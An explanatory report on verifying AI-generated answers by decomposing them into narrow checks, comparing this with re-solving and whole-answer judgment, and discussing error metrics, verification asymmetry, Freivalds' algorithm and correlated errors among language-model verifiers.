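# Verification by decomposition: checking the parts of an answer instead of solving the task again

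## Three ways to check an answer

In verification by decomposition, a checker asks several narrow questions about the answer to a complex task, settles each one separately and combines the results into a verdict. The alternatives are to do the task again, or to read the answer and form one overall opinion of it. Most of the research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, both as authors of answers and as checkers. Checking their answers has become a bottleneck. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that AI systems now produce mathematics papers much faster than referees can read them, and that a system that builds on its own poorly checked lemmas soon accumulates false ones.

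The solver is the person or model that produced an answer (also called the generator, policy or prover). The verifier is the person, model or program that decides whether to accept the answer. One model can fill both roles.

A language-model judge reads an answer, along with any rubric or reference text supplied with it, and returns a score or verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic setting in which the judge cannot look for more material. An agent with search tools is a language model that works in a loop, choosing at each step whether to run a web search, open a page or stop and answer. A deep research agent runs the same loop but has a harder task, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines as reconciling many sources and turning them into a structured report.

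### One answer, checked three times

Suppose someone asks a deep research agent for a scientist's earliest publication and its length. The agent answers that it was a 12-page conference paper from 1998. It relied on a secondary source, a profile page compiled by a third party, and never opened the scientist's own publication list. That list begins with a short journal note from 1996, so the answer is wrong even though nearly everything in it is true.

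In re-solving, the verifier does the whole task again and compares the results. Here it would search for the scientist, collect the publications, find the earliest, look up its page count and see whether it also gets a 12-page paper from 1998. A match is evidence that the answer is right. But if the same profile page tops the search results again, the verifier will repeat the agent's mistake, and the match will be very weak evidence. Mistakes that solver and verifier both tend to make are called shared errors.

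In whole-answer judgment, the verifier reads the answer, perhaps together with a record of the agent's searches, and gives one verdict or score on all of it, with no separate sub-questions. This usually takes the least computation. But this particular answer can easily pass, since the paper is real, the year is plausible and 12 pages is an ordinary length for a conference paper.

In decomposed verification, the verifier reaches its verdict by answering several narrow questions and combining the results. For this answer there might be four:

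1. Does the 1998 paper exist?
2. Is its author this scientist, and not a namesake?
3. Do the date and the length match the original paper?
4. Does the scientist's own publication list show anything earlier?

Each is a sub-question, a narrow question about the answer that the verifier can settle by itself, often by opening a single source. The third contains two questions, and a stricter verifier would split it. The first three checks support the answer. On the fourth, the verifier finds the 1996 note and rejects the answer.

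A careless decomposition would leave that fourth question out. The answer says that a certain paper exists, who wrote it, when, and how long it is, and a verifier that checks only those statements will find them all true. It will miss the task's requirement that the paper be the "earliest", which depends on papers the answer never mentions. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) measured a similar failure by giving language-model judges answers that covered only half of a reference answer. When GPT-4.1 broke these answers into claims and checked each claim, it recognised 16% of the answers as incomplete, compared with about 46% when it judged them whole. Part of that gap may come from the instructions, because only the whole-answer version explicitly mentioned completeness.

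Working systems often mix the three methods. *ODSA* (2026) instructs its verifier to test a proposed answer against every condition of the problem and to look for counterexamples. If the answer passes, the verifier solves the problem itself to confirm it. The verifier in *AgentV-RL* (2026) breaks the check of a mathematical solution into small steps, works through them in order, and reviews the whole before giving its verdict.

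### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, so measuring its errors takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* sets the goal of making the catch rate as high as possible while keeping the false rejection rate under a small limit. The limit is necessary because a verifier that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

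Suppose the research agent answers 200 questions and gets 180 right, and a verifier then judges all 200 answers.

| | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Right answers | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The catch rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false rejection rate is 18 out of 180, or 10%.

Many papers report precision, recall and F1 instead. For rejections, precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, which here is 14 out of 32, or 44%. Recall is the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low when either of them is low. Here it is 54%. Precision also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If the same verifier checked 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, it would reject 70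 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones, and its precision would rise to 88%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, has a worse problem: it can be higher for a verifier that does no checking. The verifier in the table gives 176 correct verdicts out of 200, an accuracy of 88%. A verifier that accepts every answer without reading it would be correct about the 180 right answers and score 90%.

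Real judges come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models, the newest from 2025, judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge at exactly 96% and 25% would have an accuracy of about 91%, lower than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Newer models may well do better, but accepting everything will still give high accuracy wherever wrong answers are rare.

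Two measures distinguish a useful verifier from one that accepts everything. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging what this report calls the catch rate with the share of right answers accepted. The average is 80% for the verifier in the table and 50% for one that accepts everything. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use verifier gain, the difference between the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of all answers that were right before checking. The verifier in the table accepts 168 answers, of which 162 are right, or 96%, compared with 90% before checking. Verifier gain estimates the improvement from letting the solver try again until the verifier accepts. It is zero for a verifier that accepts everything.

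Papers differ in which result they call "positive." Lu et al. and Jain et al. use it for accepting a right answer, so their recall is the share of right answers accepted. Other papers use it for rejecting a wrong answer, so their recall is the catch rate, the share of wrong answers rejected.

A verifier's catch rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 language models as verifiers with 15 as solvers and found that wrong answers from stronger solvers were harder to catch. Weaker solvers' answers more often contain contradictions or other obvious errors. A catch rate measured on one solver's answers may therefore overstate how many errors the verifier would catch in a stronger solver's answers.

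### Four stages

Decomposed verification has four stages. The verifier derives sub-questions from the task, the answer or both. It selects the ones worth asking, because each question takes time and adds another chance of a mistake. It answers them by consulting sources, calculating or reasoning. Then it combines the results into one verdict using a combination rule, such as "reject if any check fails". Automated fact-checking follows similar steps. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes systems that pick out claims worth checking, retrieve evidence and then predict whether the evidence supports each claim.

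A failure at any one stage can make the verdict wrong, even if the other stages go well. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that after a bad split, the verdict can be wrong even when every sub-claim (a single statement that can be true or false by itself) is judged correctly. The rule for combining the results matters just as much. The wrong answer in the publication example passes three checks out of four, so a verifier that went by majority would accept it. Wrong answers often pass many of their checks. In *FineVerify* (2026), which tests the answers of AI search agents one requirement at a time, 43% of the checks on wrong answers from GPT-5-mini found support for the answer, as did 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Many of those passes were probably deserved, at least for GPT-5-mini, where human reviewers agreed with 114 of the 118 judgments they looked at.

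### The central claim

The case for decomposed verification is that it can catch more wrong answers than re-solving the task or judging the answer as a whole, without rejecting too many right ones. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes a recent version of this claim for the DeepVerifier system and uses an earliest-publication task as one illustration. The argument is that narrow checks are easier than the task itself and repeat fewer of the solver's mistakes.

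In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026) asked 20 students who knew SQL, the standard language for querying databases, to check queries written by a language model. Each student checked one whole query and one divided into blocks, with a statement of what each block should compute. The students caught 36% of the errors in the whole queries and 91% in the divided ones, with no false rejections. Each rate is based on at most 20 judgments, and some of the gain may come from the explanations attached to the blocks rather than from the division. When language models did the checking, on 305 questions, the catch rate rose by only 7 to 17 percentage points.

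Narrow checks seem obviously easier in the publication example. Finding a scientist's earliest paper means searching an open-ended record, while looking for an entry before 1998 on a given list takes a minute. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested language models by having three of them write solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then check their own steps. On nearly all problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This shows only that they did better than accepting every step, because accepting every step would make the two shares equal.

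The other part of the claim is about shared errors. A verifier that goes straight to the scientist's own publication list doesn't need the profile page that misled the agent. Lu and colleagues found evidence that this kind of independence helps. When they paired 12 language models as solvers and verifiers, the verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Those verifiers judged complete answers, though, so the experiment shows the danger but not how much narrow questions reduce it. The solver and verifier can also make the same error on a sub-question. If two researchers share a name and both models confuse them, the verifier may open the wrong person's publication list and find nothing earlier than 1998.

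## Why a narrow check can be easier than finding the answer

Many tasks take far less work to check than to do. AI researchers call this the asymmetry of verification, a term that *Variation in Verification* takes from Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei's first example is Sudoku. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, but a finished grid is right if it keeps the printed digits and every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Another example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. This slightly overstates what a layperson can check, since they can see that the photos load but not whether the site protects passwords.

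Some tasks take about as long to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Other tasks take longer to check. Wei's examples are an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write, and the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose and years to test.

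These reversed cases compare checking an answer with only proposing one, which is easier than solving the task. Finding a diet known to benefit people in general would also take years of trials. But proposing is often the relevant comparison for language models, which can write a page of plausible claims in seconds whether or not the claims are true.

Preparation can make an answer easier to check. Anyone with an answer key can check the final answer to a competition mathematics problem at a glance, and a programmer can check code without reading it if there are good test cases. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. Wei suggests that a list of famous Dutch soccer players would help in checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer might not be on it. Preparation is most useful when many people answer the same question, but a deep research agent usually gets a question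 for which nobody has written a key.

Wei is mainly interested in training. The essay's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Verification is easier when people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the checks have little noise, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Checking whether a source states a given figure meets most of these conditions, but judging a long research report as a whole meets few.

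### Short certificates

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes part of this idea precise. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, evidence that lets a computer confirm the answer quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the number of steps needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

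For example, finding a factor of 8,051 other than 1 and itself by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, because the first prime that works is 83. Checking the certificate, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow, and internet security depends on it. Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that checking the factors of a product of two 1000-digit primes still takes a split second, while finding them is practically impossible.

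The P versus NP problem is whether such gaps between checking an answer and finding one are real. Lance Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally describes P = NP as meaning that everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

A recent result in mathematics shows how short a certificate can be. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move points in space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the first. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came out of work with the AI system Claude Fable.

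Checking the counterexample takes two calculations. One shows that the map's determinant is −2 everywhere. The other shows that the map sends three different points to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Together they refute the conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map with a computer proof checker on the day of the announcement, and other independent checks appeared the same day. A brute-force search for the map, by contrast, would be very unlikely to succeed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao calculates that making the determinant constant looks like satisfying 1,299 equations, while a generic polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

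### Checking a product without multiplying

Sometimes the verifier needs no certificate beyond the answer. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) that takes much less computation than multiplying them again.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the solver gets one entry wrong and returns C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

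The verifier flips a coin for each column to make a list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, the two must match. If r is (0, 1), multiplying B by r picks out B's second column, (6, 8). Multiplying A by that gives 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 and 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. But C times r is (22, 51), so C is wrong.

For 2 by 2 matrices there are only four possible choices of r:

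| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error exposed |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error exposed |

For any wrong C, of any size, at least half of the choices of r expose the error. Given a wrong entry in C, the choices can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the digit that multiplies that entry's column. Switching that digit between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error, so the gap cannot be zero both times. At least one choice in each pair must therefore expose the error.

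One trial therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most one half, and it never rejects a right one. Repeating the trial with fresh coin flips, and rejecting the product if any trial finds a mismatch, cuts the chance of a miss to at most 1 in 1,024 after ten trials and about 1 in a million after twenty. In this report's terms, the catch rate approaches 100% with more trials, while the false rejection rate stays at zero.

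The method saves no work on a 2 by 2 product. But for two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, ordinary multiplication takes about a billion steps (each a multiplication and an addition), while one trial takes about three million. Twenty trials take about 60 million steps, or 6% of the work.

The choice of quick check matters a great deal. In the three million steps that one trial takes, the verifier could recompute 3,000 individual entries of C. If one of the million entries were wrong, recomputing 3,000 of them would find the error 0.3% of the time, compared with at least 50% for the trial. Each trial combines all the entries, so an error in any of them has a good chance of showing up.

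The bound holds no matter how the solver made its mistake, as long as the solver could not predict the coin flips. Asking a language model the same sub-question twenty times gives no such guarantee, because the model may misread the same source the same way each time.

### Five conditions, five look-ups

Most questions people give research agents have no algorithm like Freivalds', but many ask for something that meets several conditions at once. Suppose someone wants a paper that appeared in 1998, was presented at a European conference, has exactly three authors, is 12 pages long, and has a first author who trained as a chemist. Suppose also that the field has 100,000 papers, that one in ten meets any given condition, independently of the others, and that exactly one paper meets all five.

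A solver that checks the papers in random order can drop each one as soon as it fails a condition, so it needs only about 1.1 look-ups per paper. But on average it must still go through half of the papers to find the right one, which takes about 56,000 look-ups, while a verifier given a named paper needs five.

Real searches are less wasteful. If a database can filter by year and place, 1,000 papers remain, and checking them against the other three conditions takes about 550 look-ups on average. That is still over a hundred times the five look-ups needed to check a proposed answer. Rejecting a wrong answer can take even fewer, because one failed condition is enough. If a paper fails exactly one of the five conditions and the verifier checks the conditions in random order, it will find the failure after three look-ups on average.

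The measured gap between finding an answer and checking it is smaller. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted AI agents' tool calls on BrowseComp, a set of questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. The model GLM-4.5 made about 75 calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one, a ratio of about four to one. Search engines narrow the gap by doing much of the filtering for the solver, and so does the fact that checking one condition can take several calls. The gap was larger on harder tasks, and on xbench-DeepSearch, a benchmark with simpler searches, finding and checking were about equally hard.

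BrowseComp is also a favourable case because its questions were designed to be easier to check than to answer. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how the question writers started from a known fact and added conditions until it seemed to be the only answer. They confirmed that up to five simple searches did not reveal it, and added conditions if another person could find it within ten minutes. Questions that arise in ordinary work aren't selected this way, so four to one may overstate the usual gap.

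Narrow checks may also be easier for language models for a reason unrelated to searching. People find it easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it unprompted, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that language models have a similar advantage. To verify a fact, a model often only has to choose between "true" and "false", whereas stating the fact requires a whole sequence of words, with a chance of going wrong at each one. Guessing accounts for some of this advantage, though, since a model that picks "true" or "false" at random will be right about half the time.

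### When the answer depends on what nobody found

The five look-ups show that a paper meets the conditions, but not that it is the only one that does. "No other paper fits" and "no earlier paper exists" are claims of absence, and NP certificates don't generally help to check them. If an earlier paper exists, the paper itself is short evidence of that, but equally short evidence that none exists is not guaranteed.

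This means that rejecting an answer can take much less work than accepting one. In the publication example, the verifier rejected the answer as soon as it found the 1996 note. If the list had shown nothing before 1998, an earlier paper could still have been missing from it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an earlier paper exists, and the verifier's search would find 80% of such papers. An empty search lowers the chance to about 5%. Getting it below 1% would require a search that finds at least 96% of such papers, which may take as much work as solving the task carefully.

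*BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, tested whether its own questions had only one correct answer, as intended. Several strong AI agents attempted an initial set of 404 difficult questions. When an agent's answer differed from the intended one, human annotators checked whether it also met all the conditions. The paper discarded 115 questions, or 28%, as ambiguous. The search found no valid alternative answers to the remaining 289, but this doesn't prove that none exist.

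Tasks that ask for a complete list have the same problem, because checking each item doesn't show what is missing. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) argues that if finding every item is hard for AI, it is just as hard for human annotators to compile the correct list and verify that it is complete.

That also limits how much preparation can help. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) studies language models that write the answer key, rubric or test suite. A model may be good at judging whether a given answer is acceptable and still leave acceptable answers off the key. Any verifier that relies on the key will then wrongly reject those answers.

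A task can involve both a claim that is easy to check and a claim that something doesn't exist. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. A program can check a proposed arrangement by testing whether each of the 11 lies inside the large hexagon and whether any of the 55 pairs overlap. Passing these 66 checks proves that the arrangement fits, but not that a smaller hexagon is impossible. AlphaEvolve can make progress without settling that, because it only has to beat the best arrangement so far.

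A claim that something is absent is easy to check when someone has already compiled a complete, well-ordered source. To confirm that a word is not in a given dictionary, a reader only has to look at the page where it would appear. A complete list of the scientist's papers in date order would make it just as easy to confirm which was the earliest, though the reader would still have to decide whether to trust that the list is complete.

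### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that people generalize too far from NP. Problems are in NP because their solutions are easy to verify, so examples from NP can show that verification is easier than generation only for problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts, so verification is impossible in general.

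Several commenters on the post objected to the comparison because writing one program of your own choosing is a much smaller job than judging every program anyone might submit. One said that a fair counterpart would be to generate all the programs that halt, which is also impossible. Another pointed out that the simplest programs to write are also simple to check, because a program with no loops and no calls to itself will certainly halt.

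Another reply was that the verifier can demand an answer that is easy to check. If a solver submits a program with no evidence that it halts, or with a proof that is too hard to follow, the verifier can send it back. This also deals with an example that one commenter preferred to Wentworth's, in which multiplying two large primes is easy but determining that a number is the product of exactly two primes can be very hard. The solver who multiplied the primes can hand them over with the answer. Websites use the same tactic when they let users write in Markdown, a simple formatting language, instead of ordinary web code, which is hard to verify as harmless. However, a verifier who uses this tactic will also turn away right answers that the solver cannot justify in a form that is easy to check.

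The most important disagreement in the thread was over whether verification is still easier than generation when an adversary chooses the input. One commenter defending the post argued that it is likely to be harder, because the verifier must then cope with any input. An attacker needs only one hole in a piece of software, while a defender has to consider all of it. A dishonest solver can likewise build an argument whose flaw is hard to find. The reply was that once somebody points out a particular hole, confirming it is much easier than finding it. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point about code in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs, but they can more easily judge a bug that a language model has pointed out.

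This helps more with rejecting an answer than with accepting one. Another commenter objected that fixing every problem an AI system reports doesn't establish that the code has no others. "This program has no security holes" is a claim of absence, like "no earlier paper exists". This limitation is less serious when delegated work needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fault than when it cannot tolerate a single miss. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that different views on how easy verification is explain much of why Wentworth and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, have different expectations about AI.

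One commenter also noted that checking an answer to a fixed yes-or-no problem never has to be harder than solving it, because the verifier can always ignore the solver's evidence and solve the problem again. But a verifier that does this risks repeating the solver's mistakes.

Narrow checks do better than solving the task again only if the answer splits into parts that are each easy to check and that together determine whether the whole answer is right. This is true when the task is to find any paper that meets five conditions, but when the task is to find a scientist's earliest paper, it is true only if the verifier has a publication list that it can trust to be complete.

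## What goes wrong when the verifier solves the task again

If a verifier solves the publication question again and also arrives at a 12-page paper from 1998, how strongly the match supports the answer depends on how often two wrong attempts would agree.

### What a match is worth

Let the solver be right with probability a and the re-solving verifier with probability r, independently of each other. When both are wrong, let c be the probability that they give the same wrong answer. If the task has one right answer, they can match in two ways. Either both are right, with probability ar, or both make the same mistake, with probability (1 − a)(1 − r)c. The chance that an agreed answer is right is therefore

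ar / (ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)c).

If the solver and the verifier are each right half the time, independently of each other, both are right in 25% of cases and both are wrong in another 25%. If they give the same wrong answer in 5% of the cases where both are wrong, matching mistakes make up only 1.25% of all cases, and an answer they agree on is right 95% of the time. If that share rises to 60%, matching mistakes make up 15% of all cases, and an agreed answer is right only 62.5% of the time.

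The same quantities give the verifier's error rates. The verifier accepts a wrong answer only if it produces the same one, so the catch rate is 1 − (1 − r)c. It rejects a right answer whenever it gets the task wrong, so the false rejection rate is 1 − r.

| c (with a = r = 50%) | Agreed answer is right | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97.5% | 50% |
| 33% | 75% | 83% | 50% |
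| 60% | 62.5% | 70% | 50% |

The last column doesn't change because c affects only wrong answers. Even a verifier whose mistakes almost never match the solver's rejects every right answer it fails to reproduce. In the first row, about a third of the answers it rejects are right. A mismatch also doesn't show which of the two attempts went wrong, or where.

Agreement between solver and verifier is weaker evidence of a right answer on harder tasks. If each is right 20% of the time and c is 60%, an agreed answer is right 9% of the time. Assuming that their failures are independent also makes agreement look more reliable than it is, because some questions are hard for everyone. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would both fail on 4% of questions if their failures were independent. If hard questions raise that to 10%, and c is 60%, an agreed answer is right 92% of the time instead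 of 96%.

Solving the task again works as a check only if a person or program can compare the two answers. Page counts are easy to compare, but two good research reports on the same question will rarely match.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured c for more than 350 language models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

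Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Replacing a verifier with a more accurate one therefore raises r but may also raise c.

Kim and colleagues also tested re-solving as a way of grading. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, and counted other models' answers as correct when they matched the judge's. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because matching mistakes counted as correct. They underrated stronger models, because a correct answer was marked wrong whenever the judge's own answer was wrong.

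Multiple-choice questions raise c because they offer only a few wrong answers. But models also share errors on open questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. On the main set of questions, the correlation between errors was 0.59 for two different models and 0.91 for two attempts by the same model. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this correlation, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions, and removing them made little difference.

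It is less clear how much it helps to choose a verifier from another company. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that read images and text, and found an average error correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs after adjusting for how capable the models were.

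Whether two models make the same errors may depend more on their capability than on who made them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one (which anyone can download) was only 0.07. But the open-weight models were less accurate, so a re-solver chosen for its independence may reject more right answers.

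### Models that check their own work

The most convenient verifier is the model that wrote the answer. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) describes papers from 2023 and 2024 which found that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback rarely fixed it and sometimes made it worse. Models have improved a great deal since then, but newer studies still find problems with self-checking.

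*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 non-reasoning models, which don't work through a problem at length before answering, by inserting the same mistake either into a user's message or into the beginning of the model's own reply. On average, the rate at which the models corrected the mistake was 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when it appeared in their own reply. For example, a model that corrected 80% of the mistakes in users' messages would correct about 28% of the same mistakes in its own replies. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the drop, so the models had the knowledge to correct it.

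This suggests giving the verifier the answer in a fresh conversation, as somebody else's work, but that may not help much with the mistakes models actually make. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4% to 11%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when models judged complete answers. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. The stronger families had less to gain from a separate self-check, perhaps because they already checked their work as they went. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of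 Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, changed only the checker. Small models answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers differed, a checker examined them and could overturn the majority. When the solver did the checking, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on each of three benchmarks. When the much larger gpt-oss-120b followed the same instructions, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points.

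A weak checker does harm by overruling votes that are more reliable than its approval. On grade-school problems, an answer given by three of the four attempts was right 78% of the time, and an answer given by only one was right 10% of the time. Preferring the one-vote answer because the checker approved it is justified only if the checker approves right answers at least 32 times as often as wrong ones. The self-checking models approved right answers only 1.6 times as often, while gpt-oss-120b approved them 47.5 times as often. The procedure also called the checker only when the four attempts disagreed, so it could not catch errors in unanimous answers, 46% of which were wrong on the hardest benchmark.

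This experiment also shows that narrow questions don't automatically remove shared errors. The checker had to quote each fact that a solution relied on and mark whether the solution used it correctly. In one problem, someone earns $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The self-checking model quoted that condition word for word, then approved a formula that included pay for every mowing.

Even with gpt-oss-120b as the checker, the quoting procedure did worse than asking directly which candidate was right, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points on the three benchmarks. The main problem was that it rejected right candidates. It approved 87% of them on the easiest benchmark but only 25% on the hardest. Agrawal and colleagues could not establish why.

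### Asking the same verifier again

Repeated verdicts from one language model are not independent, unlike the trials in Freivalds' method. Han works out how this affects a series of checks that an answer must pass.

In Han's model, each wrong answer has its own chance of passing a check. Some are obviously wrong, while others pass almost every time. Suppose that half of the answers are right and always pass, that wrong answers pass 30% of the time on average, and that two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

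| Checks passed | Share of surviving answers that are right, if checks are independent | The same share in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The gap arises because the first check removes 70% of wrong answers, and the rest are mostly ones that this verifier tends to miss. The second check lets through 51% of them, and the tenth lets through 86% of the wrong answers that reach it. If one wrong answer in ten always passed, no number of checks could push the share of right answers above 91%.

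False rejections can make extra checks harmful. In another of Han's examples, right answers pass a check 67% of the time on average, but some are much more likely to pass than others. Among answers that pass every check, the share that are right rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. It falls because fewer right answers than wrong ones nearly always pass in this example, so a long series of checks eventually removes right answers faster than wrong ones. Even at the peak, the five checks have rejected 82% of the right answers.

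Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, so the results show how correlation affects checks but not how correlated real checks are. Two verdicts on each of a large set of wrong answers would be enough to estimate the correlation. Han recommends measuring it and, if it is high, spending money on a different model, tool or source of evidence instead of more checks.

Results from real models also suggest that repetition can make verification less accurate. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), taking the majority of repeated verdicts cut GPT-OSS 20B's score on one mathematics-checking test from 76% to 32%. The paper attributes the drop to voting reinforcing a mistake that the model makes consistently. This can't be the whole explanation, because if 68% of majority verdicts are wrong, at least 34% of the individual verdicts must be wrong too, compared with 24% of the original ones. The repeated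 verdicts were probably less accurate even before voting.

Using different models as checkers helps less than one would expect from their number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best single member scored 71.8%. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible, though, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and the test deliberately included many sentences on which people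 disagree.

### Solving or verifying on the same budget

Solving the task again looks better with many attempts. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model solves the same problem several times and returns the most common answer. This needs no verifier, and it can still return the right answer when one attempt fails. A fair comparison with verification has to count the compute both methods use.

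In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to verify. The verifier wrote up to 32 assessments of each solution, and the solution's final score was their average. Each assessment could be twice as long as a solution, so checking one solution 32 times could take as much compute as writing 64 more.

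Voting did better than verification on the same computing budget. Verification needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Verification looked better when both methods had the same number of solutions, and it matched voting with a quarter as many.

Verification helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement reached 30%. Training the verifier cut the computation it needed by a factor of up to 16. The result is less discouraging for decomposed verification than it looks, because this verifier repeatedly assessed whole solutions, and a few short look-ups would take much less computation than 32 long assessments.

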